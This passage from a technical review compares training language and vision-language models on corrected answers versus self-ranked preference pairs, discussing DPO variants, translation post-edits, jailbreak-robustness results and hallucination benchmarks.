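Experts are most useful where no reference exists, as when they edited legal answers for *Thomson*. Experience in the general field may not be enough, though. The OpenAI reviewers knew Python, but their reviews were worse when they did not know the particular library.

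### Training with unreliable supervisors

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested what happens when a model is more capable than its supervisors. In most of the experiments, a small model supervised a larger one, for example a 2-billion-parameter model supervising one with 7 or 70 billion. The small model wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built on the same small model compared pairs of the larger model's samples for DPO. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

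After supervised training on small models' answers, the larger models did better than the small ones, though much worse than they would have with correct examples. DPO on the unreliable comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse.

Ye and colleagues trace the problem to $\beta$, which controls how far DPO lets the model move. With perfect comparisons, a small $\beta$ worked best because the model had many bad behaviors to remove. With unreliable comparisons, a small $\beta$ led the model to fit the supervisor's mistakes. A large $\beta$ prevented this, but also most of the improvement. Keeping only the comparisons the classifier was most confident about helped a little. After one round on the mathematics task, accuracy was 36% with the most confident 15% of the comparisons and 32% with all of them.

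Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the example answers. The developer splits the examples in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts in the other half. The supervisor compares each new answer with the existing one, and the better-looking one stays in the dataset. At most 15% of the examples change per round. The developer then trains a fresh model on the revised set, so no model inherits the errors of the previous one.

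This did better than DPO in all four settings with small-model supervisors. The comparisons were essential, because accuracy fell when Ye and colleagues replaced examples without comparing answers first. They argue that the examples will improve as long as the supervisor is right more than half the time, but the improvement also depends on how good the new answers are. Suppose that in 30 cases only the old answer is right and in 10 cases only the new one is. A supervisor who is right 60% of the time would gain 6 correct answers and lose 12. The method works because models trained on flawed examples tend to outperform those examples.

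Ye and colleagues also hired people and gave them one to two minutes to write each answer and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later chose the model's correct explanation over that answer. Over two rounds of 1,000 comparisons, refinement kept improving the model. DPO improved it slowly with a large $\beta$, and quickly but only briefly with a small one. The results most resembled the simulations with poor examples and good comparisons, so even hurried people seem to have compared these answers fairly reliably.

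The experiments are good evidence that weak comparisons can be more useful for choosing training examples than for DPO. They didn't test corrected pairs, since the better-looking text replaced an old example and nobody edited a draft or used the old version as a rejected answer. They also didn't test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

### Which errors each source tolerates

Random errors do the least harm to rankings. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same gradient factor of one half, so reversing a share $\epsilon$ of the labels at random leaves about $1-2\epsilon$ of the average gradient. An 8% error rate leaves 84%, and a 25% error rate leaves half. Later in training, as the model learns the right order, the factor shrinks for correctly labeled pairs and grows for reversed ones, so the errors gain influence. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that unreliable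 comparisons require a larger $\beta$, and is a reason to stop training early when labels are noisy.

Errors that a corrector overlooks do the least harm, because they appear in both the original and the corrected response and so mostly cancel. False corrections are much more harmful. When rankers reverse the labels on similar pairs, their mistakes partly offset one another, but if a corrector inserts a false date, there may be no other pair to contradict it. Consistent bias is dangerous in both sources, but it can spread faster through corrections because the corrector isn't limited to what the model samples.

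These comparisons rest mostly on calculation. None of the studies above trained a model on corrections with a known error rate, or compared a ranker and a corrector with measured error rates on the same drafts. A direct test would introduce errors into 5%, 10% and 20% of a set of verified corrections and a set of verified rankings, train models on each, and count the false statements in the models' new answers. It should include both scattered mistakes and one mistake repeated throughout, since a repeated mistake is probably more harmful and easier to miss.

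## Direct comparisons on language tasks

Several studies have compared training the same language model on self-ranked pairs with training it on pairs containing outside text. Some used real corrections as the outside text, while others used fresh external answers, which are weak evidence about corrections because they keep nothing of the model's draft.

### Revisions by GPT-4-turbo

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested corrected pairs and self-ranked pairs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the corrected pairs, GPT-4-turbo revised one answer to each of 32,000 prompts. For the self-ranked pairs, Llama wrote two answers to each of the same prompts, and GPT-4-turbo picked the one that was clearer, more correct and more engaging. The researchers trained with several losses for 18 passes through the data, saving a checkpoint after each.

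The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August 2024 version. The table gives the change in points for the best checkpoint and for the mean of all 18. The last column gives the change in length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, averaged over the two checkpoints that did best on MixEval-Hard.

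| Pairs | Loss | June, best | June, mean | August, best | August, mean | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ranked | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 | +4.98 |
| Self-ranked | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 | +5.51 |
| Self-ranked | APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 | +7.63 |
| Corrected | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 | +2.65 |
| Corrected | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 | +5.08 |
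| Corrected | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 | −6.30 |
| Fresh external answer | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 | −2.89 |
| Fresh external answer | Supervised | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 | +6.99 |

With APO-zero, a loss designed for cases where the chosen answers are better than the model's usual ones, training on corrected pairs raised scores on the June questions by up to 7.65 points, and training on self-ranked pairs raised them by up to 4.65. With plain DPO, self-ranked pairs did better, with a gain of 4.00 points compared with 0.55 for corrected pairs. Both differences nearly disappeared on the August questions, where corrected pairs led by 0.6 points with APO-zero and trailed by 0.15 with DPO.

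The best-checkpoint figures overstate every method's performance, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues picked the best of 18 checkpoints by its score on the test. If 18 equally good checkpoints differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to the spread here, the best would score about 3.6 points above the mean. The means are more reliable, although they understate a method that peaks early and then overfits. When each source uses the loss that gave it the highest mean, corrected pairs lead by 1.3 points on both versions of the test.

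The June version has only 988 questions, so the best corrected model's 3-point lead amounts to about 30 questions. If the two models disagreed on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points. The corrected model scored 49.2% on the trivia questions, against 42.4% for the self-ranked one, but it did worse on the next two largest groups, exam questions (39.0% against 42.0%) and reading comprehension (58.7% against 64.3%). Llama-3 had started at 34.3% on the trivia. It is unlikely to have learned enough of the tested facts from revised answers to general prompts to explain the whole gain, so part of it probably came from a change in how the model answers questions.

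Ranking did better than corrections on AlpacaEval 2, with a best result of 7.63 points against 5.08. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust this benchmark less because a judge model picks the winner without a known answer. They also suspect that its length correction fails for models whose answers are nearly always long. That is a good reason to doubt the 6.99-point result for supervised training on fresh answers, which lengthened the model's answers by 1,883 characters. But length doesn't explain ranking's lead over corrections, because those two models' answers grew by only 386 and 520 characters.

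GPT-4-turbo wrote both the revisions and the fresh answers. DPO on the fresh answers made the model worse on every measure in the table, while supervised training on the same text helped. So the text was good enough to learn from, and the harm came from contrasting it with the model's drafts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that corrections work because the revision closely matches the draft. This is a convincing explanation of why revisions beat fresh answers, but a less convincing one of why they beat self-ranked pairs, because two drafts overlap almost as much as a draft and its revision. The chosen answers in the revision pairs may just have been better, since GPT-4-turbo wrote them and Llama-3 wrote the self-ranked ones.

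A further experiment gives some support to the idea that corrections have an advantage because the two responses in each pair match closely. Every pair was split into two examples, one labeled good and the other bad, and models were trained on them with losses that need no pairs. Corrections then lost nearly all their advantage. With the better of two such losses for each source, the mean scores differed by at most 0.2 points on both versions of the test.

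This study also used a weak form of ranking. With a perfect ranker, the better of two samples is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the model's mean quality, about half the gain from picking the best of five. GPT-4-turbo had to choose between two drafts even when they were equally good, and the study kept the close calls.

### Marked passages, rewritten by the model

CH-Wang and colleagues tested corrections that were not written by a stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each question in a demanding set about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as wordiness or factual errors, and then chose the better answer. They disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer.

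Llama next rewrote its own answer, repairing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. An answer with five disliked passages therefore yields a chain of six versions. Adjacent versions form a pair that differs by one repair, and the first and last versions form a pair that differs by all five. There were 277 chains and 1,303 repairs in total.

The resulting models competed on new questions. The table gives their Elo scores. The larger the gap between two models' scores, the more often the higher-rated model wins.

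| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised training on final rewrites | | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two samples, ranked by annotators | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First repair over original | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Final rewrite over original | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each version over the one before, subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each version over the one before, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

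Human comparisons gave the model trained on stepwise edits an Elo rating of 1634 and the model trained on ranked pairs 1465. On the usual Elo scale, the first would win about 73% of comparisons with the second. The human evidence is limited because four annotators made 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, which leaves 12 or 13 for each pairing of the seven models. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or from a win rate of 51% to one of 81%. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts and put the gap at 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291. It is fairly safe to conclude that training on edited pairs worked better here, but how much difference people would notice is uncertain. Neither the annotators nor the model judge found a clear difference between full rewrites and stepwise edits.

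Limited agreement among the annotators helps explain why ranking did poorly. On 100 items that all of them labeled, their choices of the better answer had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this is less worrying than it looks, because nobody had to mark every fault, and two annotators who marked different passages might accept each other's complaints. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask the annotators whether they would.

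The training stages also differed. The models for edited pairs had supervised training before APO-down, whereas the model for ranked pairs went straight to DPO, because a dataset of ranked pairs contains no rewrites to imitate. Supervised training alone did not change the Elo score, so it doesn't account for the gains by itself, but it could have made APO-down more effective by making the edited text more probable. Training on ranked pairs from the same supervised checkpoint would have shown whether it did.

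The comparison offers mild evidence against the worry that small edits improve an answer too little to teach a model anything. With 277 pairs each, single repairs drawn from anywhere in the chain did about as well as complete rewrites (1620 and 1612), although all the models compared had already trained on the complete rewrites. Always using the first repair did worse, at 1525, perhaps because it taught the model only about faults near the beginning of an answer.

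### Corrected steps in mathematics

In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) compared the two sources on individual steps of mathematical reasoning. A person or GPT-4 found the first wrong step in each of a model's incorrect solutions. That step became the rejected text, and the correct steps before it became part of the prompt. For the chosen step, the researchers either had GPT-4 correct the mistake or had the model continue several times from the last correct step, then kept the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer.

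A fine-tuned Qwen2-7B solved 54.8% of the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set before preference training, 55.1% after training with GPT-4's corrections, and 55.8% after training with its own steps. Lai and colleagues say this shows the critical role of the model's own data, but the two trained models' scores differ by only 35 problems. If the models disagreed on a tenth of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 percentage points, so chance could well explain the 0.7-point gap. The model's own steps had also been checked to confirm that they could lead to the right answer. If GPT-4's steps were not checked this way, some of them may have been wrong.

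Their explanation is that the gradient fades, which happens faster than usual here because they set $\beta$ to 0.4. Raising a single token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 then cuts the gradient factor to 0.08, compared with 0.35 at $\beta=0.1$. A corrected step contains many tokens, several of which may be improbable, so the training signal could have faded before the model learned GPT-4's version. A run with a smaller $\beta$ would have tested this explanation.

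Finding the mistake mattered about as much as who corrected it. In a test with 5,000 pairs, ordinary DPO on whole solutions reached 55.0%, while training on single steps reached 55.8%. A 72-billion-parameter model started at 61.7% and reached 62.5% with whole solutions and 64.1% with single steps. Lai and colleagues therefore used a hybrid in which an outside judge finds the mistake and the model writes the correction.

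That hybrid works only when the model can finish the problem from the last correct step. If it can't, the problem yields no preference pair, yet a corrector should help most in those cases. Yang, Bai and colleagues found that on very hard problems, one-step corrections made with a reference solution did better than plain reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible if the model's own steps are slightly better when it can produce correct ones, and corrections are useful when it can't.

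In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues measured the value of a model's own solutions more thoroughly, but they used supervised training and compared against fresh solutions from stronger models. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on solutions that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote for between 8,000 and 128,000 problems. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from each trained model, kept up to four correct ones, and trained the original model on those. This worked about as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. The original model also assigned the self-generated solutions higher probability, which Setlur and colleagues think made them easier to learn without memorizing.

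This is good evidence that probable text is easier to learn from, but it doesn't show that models can do without outside text, because they could write these solutions only after training on solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini. When Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and added more of the model's own solutions, accuracy stopped improving, and on grade-school problems it eventually fell. Some solutions with right answers contained wrong steps, and further sampling added more of these to the training data.

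Like Lai and colleagues, they found that locating mistakes helped. Ordinary DPO gained little as the number of problems grew. When the rejected solution stopped at the first step from which the model seldom recovered, DPO improved steadily, and the benefit was equal to that of using about eight times as many correct solutions.

### Fresh answers and jailbreaks

The strongest result for self-ranked pairs comes from safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on preference pairs built from the same 10,000 safety prompts. In one dataset, an answer GPT-4o wrote from scratch was always chosen over the trained model's own answer. In another, a reward model ranked several answers from the model being trained. A third paired the best- and worst-scoring answers from a pool of 11 models that included GPT-4o.

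They then gave each model 100 harmful requests designed to test resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a successful attack, so a lower success rate is better.

| Model | GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Ranked answers from 11 models | Model's own answers, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
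| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 52% | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 39% | 29% |

The difference between the outer columns is far too large to be due to chance and appears in all six models. Wang and colleagues found the same order with prompts from another safety dataset. The sources gave almost identical results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. With a cruder measure of attack success, based on keywords in the reply, the average gap falls from about 40 points to 23, and the two sources are about equal for Llama-2-7B.

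The comparison changes both the source of the answers and how they are labeled. GPT-4o's answer was always labeled as preferred, even if the model had also refused the request. Such a pair lowers the probability of a good refusal, which is how Razin and colleagues made two models less safe. The reward model could instead label an unsafe answer as rejected. In the middle column, the reward model chose from a pool of answers by 11 models, which included plenty of outside text. The average attack rate was 22%, much closer to the 14% for the models' own answers than to the 54% for GPT-4o's, which suggests that the labeling matters a lot. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which the reward model also ranks GPT-4o's answers against the model's own. That would be the fairest comparison, but they report no safety results for it.

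They think the models learned to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of how to be safe. A linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly, while its scores for self-ranked answers overlapped. During DPO, the loss on the GPT-4o pairs dropped almost to zero within a few steps, but the resulting models were unsafe. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs whose two answers were neither very easy nor very hard to tell apart.

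This fits a shortcut, but even a simple shortcut could make the loss fall quickly. With $\beta=0.1$, raising the log-probability of a 200-token preferred answer by only 0.15 per token gives it an implicit reward of 3. If the rejected answer's probability doesn't change, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.05. A slight general shift toward GPT-4o's phrasing would be enough to do this. In self-ranked pairs, both answers have the same phrasing habits, so such a shift would raise the probability of both and wouldn't reduce the loss.

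Attempts to identify the shortcut failed. Wang and colleagues took pairs whose chosen answers came from the original dataset, which had done as badly as GPT-4o's, and evened out the lengths, removed formatting marks, and kept only pairs with equally relevant answers. The attack rate went from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53%, respectively. A subtler cue may remain, or the labels may be the problem. None of the datasets contained corrections, so it is unclear whether a minimal edit that makes an unsafe answer safe would have the same effect.

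### Post-edits in translation

Translation is one of the few fields where people routinely correct machine output. Agencies call the corrected text a post-edit and usually discard the draft. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) kept both the drafts and the post-edits and used them as preference pairs. They cite earlier work in which people ranked translations less reliably than they scored them on a five-point scale, since one translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful. A post-editor avoids that choice by revising the draft into a version meant to be better.

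Tower-Base, an open multilingual model, was trained on 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples using IPO, a variant of DPO that targets a fixed gap between the two answers. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, a model that rates translations out of 100.

| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Supervised, on post-edits | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 |
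| Supervised, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |

In the Russian experiments, Tower-Base often translated the instruction and ignored the source text. Preference training alone, which contrasts two translations, did little to stop this. After supervised training fixed the problem, IPO added almost a point. Both final models scored higher than the human post-edits, which had 97.01 and 93.78, but these scores come from a model that rates translations, and its ratings may not match readers' preferences.

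Supervised training alone raised the probability of the faulty drafts as well as the post-edits, and in Russian it raised the probability of the drafts more. IPO widened the gap in favor of the post-edits in both languages, which is a good reason for agencies to keep their drafts. But other translation systems had written the drafts, so the post-edits were not corrections of Tower-Base's own mistakes. Berger and colleagues also did not train any model on ranked samples.

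*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the drafts come from a much weaker system. The setting is translation at Amazon, where the available post-edits correct an older system's drafts, and the newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, already produces better translations than most of those post-edits. The edits still contain useful information, for example about the company's preferred style. In Hindi, 55% of the post-edits were closer to the old system's draft than to the new model's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's.

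Seven automatic judges checked each translated segment for problems such as wrong terminology or poor style. Ordinary DPO on 24,000 Hindi post-edits barely changed the share of segments that passed every check (−0.4 points), while supervised training raised it by 1.8 points. Dhaipule and colleagues combined APO-down with a penalty for making the model's own original translation less likely. This raised the share by 7.4 points, and adding a KL penalty at every token brought the gain to 14.9. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points. However, the share of segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the automatic judges and 3.5 according to the translators. On Turkish, with unfiltered edits, the overall gain was 4.6 points.

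A stronger model can learn something from old corrections if the loss doesn't push it to imitate them. It is unknown whether it would learn more from them than from ranking. Dhaipule and colleagues didn't include a baseline in which the automatic judges ranked several of GPT-OSS's own translations, which would have required no human edits.

In *LocQE*, Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) found that widely used models for scoring translations miss errors in numbers, spacing and punctuation when companies adapt text for another market. They trained a better scorer on post-edits. A small number of corrections can therefore improve the scorer used for ranking, which can then label as many samples as the developer wants. *North Small Translate* (2026) instead uses scores to filter corrections. A stronger model post-edits a draft, and the developers keep the pair only if a scoring method rates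 the new version higher. This should catch many harmful edits, except where the scorer misses the same errors as the editing model.

Edits by models also tend to be broad. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) studied literary translation in seven language pairs and found that models revising a draft were no more likely to change words the original translator model had been unsure about than other words. The paper interprets this as general polishing instead of targeted repair. The result doesn't show that the edits missed the errors, because a model can be confidently wrong, but it is consistent with GPT-4-turbo's extensive rewriting.

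*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) describes data that could support a closer comparison. The dataset has 6,193 English segments, each with nine machine translations and one reviewed human post-edit. A researcher could train one model on the best and worst of the nine translations and another on a draft and its post-edit. Because the nine translations come from several systems, this would compare ranking with correcting in general, but would not test ranking of a model's own samples.

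### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from treating fresh answers and corrections as the same thing. Fresh answers did badly with DPO in both the GPT-4-turbo experiments and the safety study, but neither result is evidence against corrections. In the GPT-4-turbo experiments, corrections were far less harmful than fresh answers by the same model.

Among the studies with real corrections, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues and CH-Wang and colleagues found an advantage for correction, while Lai and colleagues, in *Step-DPO*, found a slight advantage for the model's own text. None of these studies put equal effort into the two sources. In the first two, a self-ranked pair reflected a single choice between two drafts, while a corrected pair reflected a full revision by GPT-4-turbo or an annotator's comments on several passages. In *Step-DPO*, an outside judge found the error in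 the model's own steps, and the repair was checked against a known answer. The safety study had a similar imbalance, since a reward model labeled the self-ranked pairs while GPT-4o's were labeled automatically. Each time, the source with more checking or guidance performed better. The results may therefore reflect the amount of guidance as much as who wrote the text.

The loss is the other large factor. Switching from APO-down to APO-zero changed the best June result for corrected pairs by 8.7 points, nearly three times the headline difference between the sources. Results for self-ranked pairs changed much less. Wherever researchers used plain DPO or its step-by-step version for both sources, the model's own text performed as well as corrections or better. Corrections were clearly better only with other losses. A developer who compares the sources using only DPO will therefore probably prefer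 ranking, but might reach the opposite conclusion after trying two or three losses.

It is also uncertain whether these results apply to newer models. The three studies with both real corrections and a self-generated alternative used Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, all released in 2024, and CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method would improve a frontier model. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a corrector to fix, but its drafts are also harder to rank, and its remaining mistakes may appear in every draft.

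## Direct comparisons on tasks with images

Image descriptions are a good test of the two sources because a checker can compare almost every statement with the picture, but the published results conflict. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues found that 200 human corrections did about as well as 2,200 human rankings. A few months later, largely the same team found in *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) that ranking a model's own samples worked much better than training on those corrections. Yang and colleagues then found corrections ahead again using OPA-DPO, which trains the model on the corrections before DPO begins. Most of these experiments used LLaVA-1.5.

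### How researchers measure hallucination

In Object HalBench, a model describes photographs in detail. People have already labeled the objects in each photograph, so software can find objects that the description names but the photograph lacks. The benchmark measures the share of descriptions with at least one invented object and the share of object mentions that are invented. AMBER works in much the same way on 1,004 images and also measures coverage, the share of labeled objects that the description mentions. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 using a human answer and a list of objects, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination.

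Coverage matters because a model can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects. If each object mention has a 2% chance of being wrong, a description that names ten objects contains an error about 18% of the time, and one that names five contains an error about 10% of the time. In the AMBER results listed by Yu, Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V hallucinated in 30.7% of its descriptions and covered 67.1% of the objects. Their trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 13.6% of its descriptions but covered 48.6% of the objects, so its lower hallucination rate may not mean that it recognizes objects more accurately.

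The share of invented mentions is a partial safeguard, since it stays the same if a model omits real and invented objects in equal proportion. But it falls if the model omits low-confidence objects. Suppose a picture contains ten objects, and a description names five of them plus one that isn't there. Its share of invented mentions is 17% and its coverage is 50%. If the model drops the invented object and a low-confidence real one, these become 0% and 40%. Many users would prefer the second description, even though the model has not learned to recognize anything new.

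MMHal-Bench covers more than objects, but its grades are less reliable. *RLHF-V* found that GPT-4 often could not detect hallucinations because the benchmark's notes on each image were incomplete, so it used human judges instead. In a later check for *RLAIF-V*, people agreed with 85 of 100 comparisons based on GPT-4's grades. The benchmark is also small, so a five-point lead amounts to about five answers.

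The object benchmarks don't count errors about positions, numbers or actions, so Yu and colleagues built MHumanEval, in which people mark every kind of hallucination in 146 answers. Their model, trained on corrections, invented objects in 12.2% of its Object HalBench descriptions, slightly less than GPT-4V's 13.6%. But on MHumanEval, people found a hallucination in 55.5% of its answers, compared with 45.9% of GPT-4V's.

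### RLHF-V

*RLHF-V* used Muffin, a model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers, and then trained it on about 1,400 human corrections with their weighted version of DPO.

On MHumanEval, the share of answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. VQAv2 alone brought it down to 65.1%, half of the total drop. Invented objects became less common only with the corrections, appearing in 33.6% of answers at the start, 34.3% after VQAv2 and 21.9% after the corrections. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference, since ordinary DPO without it reached 57.5% overall, about three answers worse.

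The corrected model was also less likely to name objects just because they are typical of a scene. Yu and colleagues took ten common objects for each of four scenes, such as kitchens and streets. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate for these objects was 9.2 points higher in the matching scenes than overall, GPT-4V's was 5.0 points higher, and the corrected model's was 1.7 points higher. Yu and colleagues give no figure for Muffin before training, so the corrections may not explain all of the difference.

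The comparison with rankings replaced the corrections with 2,200 human preferences from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. The result is impressive, but the corrections were of Muffin's own answers, whereas the rankings had been collected for a different model. The experiment therefore changed both the kind of feedback and the model whose mistakes the data contained. The same corrections helped the original LLaVA less, lowering its hallucination rate by 5.9% in relative terms, compared with 26% for Muffin, although VQAv2 contributed to Muffin's improvement.

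### RLAIF-V

*RLAIF-V* uses no human labels. The model answers each prompt several times under identical settings. A language model splits each answer into claims, such as "the clock reads around 11:20", and another program turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. Given the image and a question, a labeler model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". An answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely, and any answer can be paired as the chosen one with a lower-scoring answer.

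Counting wrong claims favors answers that make fewer claims. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped pairs with very short chosen answers until the average difference in length was less than a word. They kept at most two pairs per prompt, trained with DPO, and repeated the process with fresh samples for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each.

With LLaVA-NeXT, a 34-billion-parameter model, as the labeler, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench descriptions that contained invented objects fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, below the labeler's own 12.6%. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MHumanEval fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. OmniLMM-12B labeled its own samples and improved from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench, so the method doesn't require a stronger labeler.

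Sampling from the model being trained was of little use without a careful labeler to rank the samples. When the labeler gave each answer a single overall score, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% when it checked each answer's claims. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 20.6% with claim-by-claim checks (lower is better) and 53.1% with overall scores, which is practically no improvement.

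Yu and colleagues then compared the sources directly by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. The last column gives accuracy on AMBER's separate set of yes-or-no questions.

| Preference pairs | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of mentions | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 27.8% | 73.5% |
| Human corrections over the drafts they corrected | 28.5% | 12.3% | 76.4% |
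| Human-corrected answers over LLaVA-1.5's own | 25.7% | 11.8% | 73.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5's own samples, ranked | 10.1% | 4.7% | 80.1% |

No row tests a correction of LLaVA-1.5-7B's own draft, so this apparently decisive win for ranking doesn't show that ranking beats such corrections. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the drafts that people corrected, the original LLaVA wrote 28.8%, and three other models wrote the rest. The first set of human pairs therefore contained no text by the model being trained. In the second set, the rejected answers were LLaVA-1.5's own, but the chosen ones were edits of other models' drafts, so for LLaVA-1.5 they amounted to new external answers.

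*RLHF-V* found that correcting the trained model's answers worked better than ranking another model's answers, while *RLAIF-V* found that ranking the trained model's answers worked better than correcting other models' answers. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the data should show the trained model's own mistakes, but they don't establish whether it is better to rank its answers or correct them.

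Preference pairs don't always need to come from the model being trained. Yu and colleagues trained four other models on pairs sampled and ranked by OmniLMM-12B. All four hallucinated less, and some improved more than OmniLMM had. They also compared where different models go wrong, using average grades on the eight question types in MMHal-Bench. LLaVA-1.5's grades had a correlation of 0.81 with OmniLMM's, but about −0.1 with those of Muffin and the original LLaVA. These correlations are rough, since each is based on only eight averages of 12 questions, but they are consistent with the view that pairs are useful when they contain mistakes the trained model also makes, whatever their source.

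### OPA-DPO

Yang and colleagues were the first of these groups to test corrections of LLaVA-1.5's own answers. The model answered 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V reviewed each answer sentence by sentence. It made minimal corrections, scored each sentence's accuracy from 1 to 4, and labeled errors as misreadings of the image or mistakes of language. It could also add a sentence if the answer lacked something essential. In one example, GPT-4V's feedback contained hallucinations.

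Every prompt also had a "ground truth" answer from an existing dataset. Training began with two passes of supervised fine-tuning on both the corrected and the ground-truth answers. Four passes of DPO followed, with the model's original answer as the rejected answer and each of the other two as a preferred answer.

The DPO stage had an extra term to make the model pay attention to the picture. For an image $m$, a copy $m'$ with 30% of its pixels masked, and a good answer $y$, it is

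$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m')}\Big).$$

This term is the DPO loss with one answer and two images instead of one prompt and two answers. A model that ignores the image would give the answer the same probability with either image, so the model can only lower this term by relying more on the image.

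Yang and colleagues also meant to give more weight to faulty sentences and their corrections, but the weights printed in the paper do the opposite, falling from 2.5 for a sentence without errors to 1.0 for one that is completely wrong. This may be a misprint. The discrepancy hardly matters, because removing these weights and a similar set for the image term raised the hallucination rate on AMBER only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

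The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The Object HalBench column gives the share of descriptions with an invented object.

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 61% |
| First stage only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% | 52% |
| DPO stage only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% | – |
| Both stages (OPA-DPO) | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% | 45% |
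| RLAIF-V, 16,000 examples | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.0% | 38% |

Adding the first stage before DPO reduced hallucinations on AMBER from 22.6% to 11.6%. Coverage was almost the same with and without it (47.9% and 48.0%), so the reduction can't be the result of mentioning fewer objects. Supervised training alone also reduced hallucinations and slightly raised coverage.

It is less clear that corrections need such a stage. Yang and colleagues also list HSA-DPO, another group's method, in which one model finds hallucinated sentences and another rewrites them. It goes straight to preference training. That group reported an AMBER hallucination rate of 13.4% on LLaVA-1.5-13B with 8,000 examples, close to OPA-DPO's 12.8%. Without the first stage, Yang and colleagues' own version of DPO reached only 27.5% on the same model. HSA-DPO's additional data may explain part of the gap, but Yang and colleagues'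 DPO stage may also have been too weak by itself, as its low learning rate suggests.

### What the model leaves out

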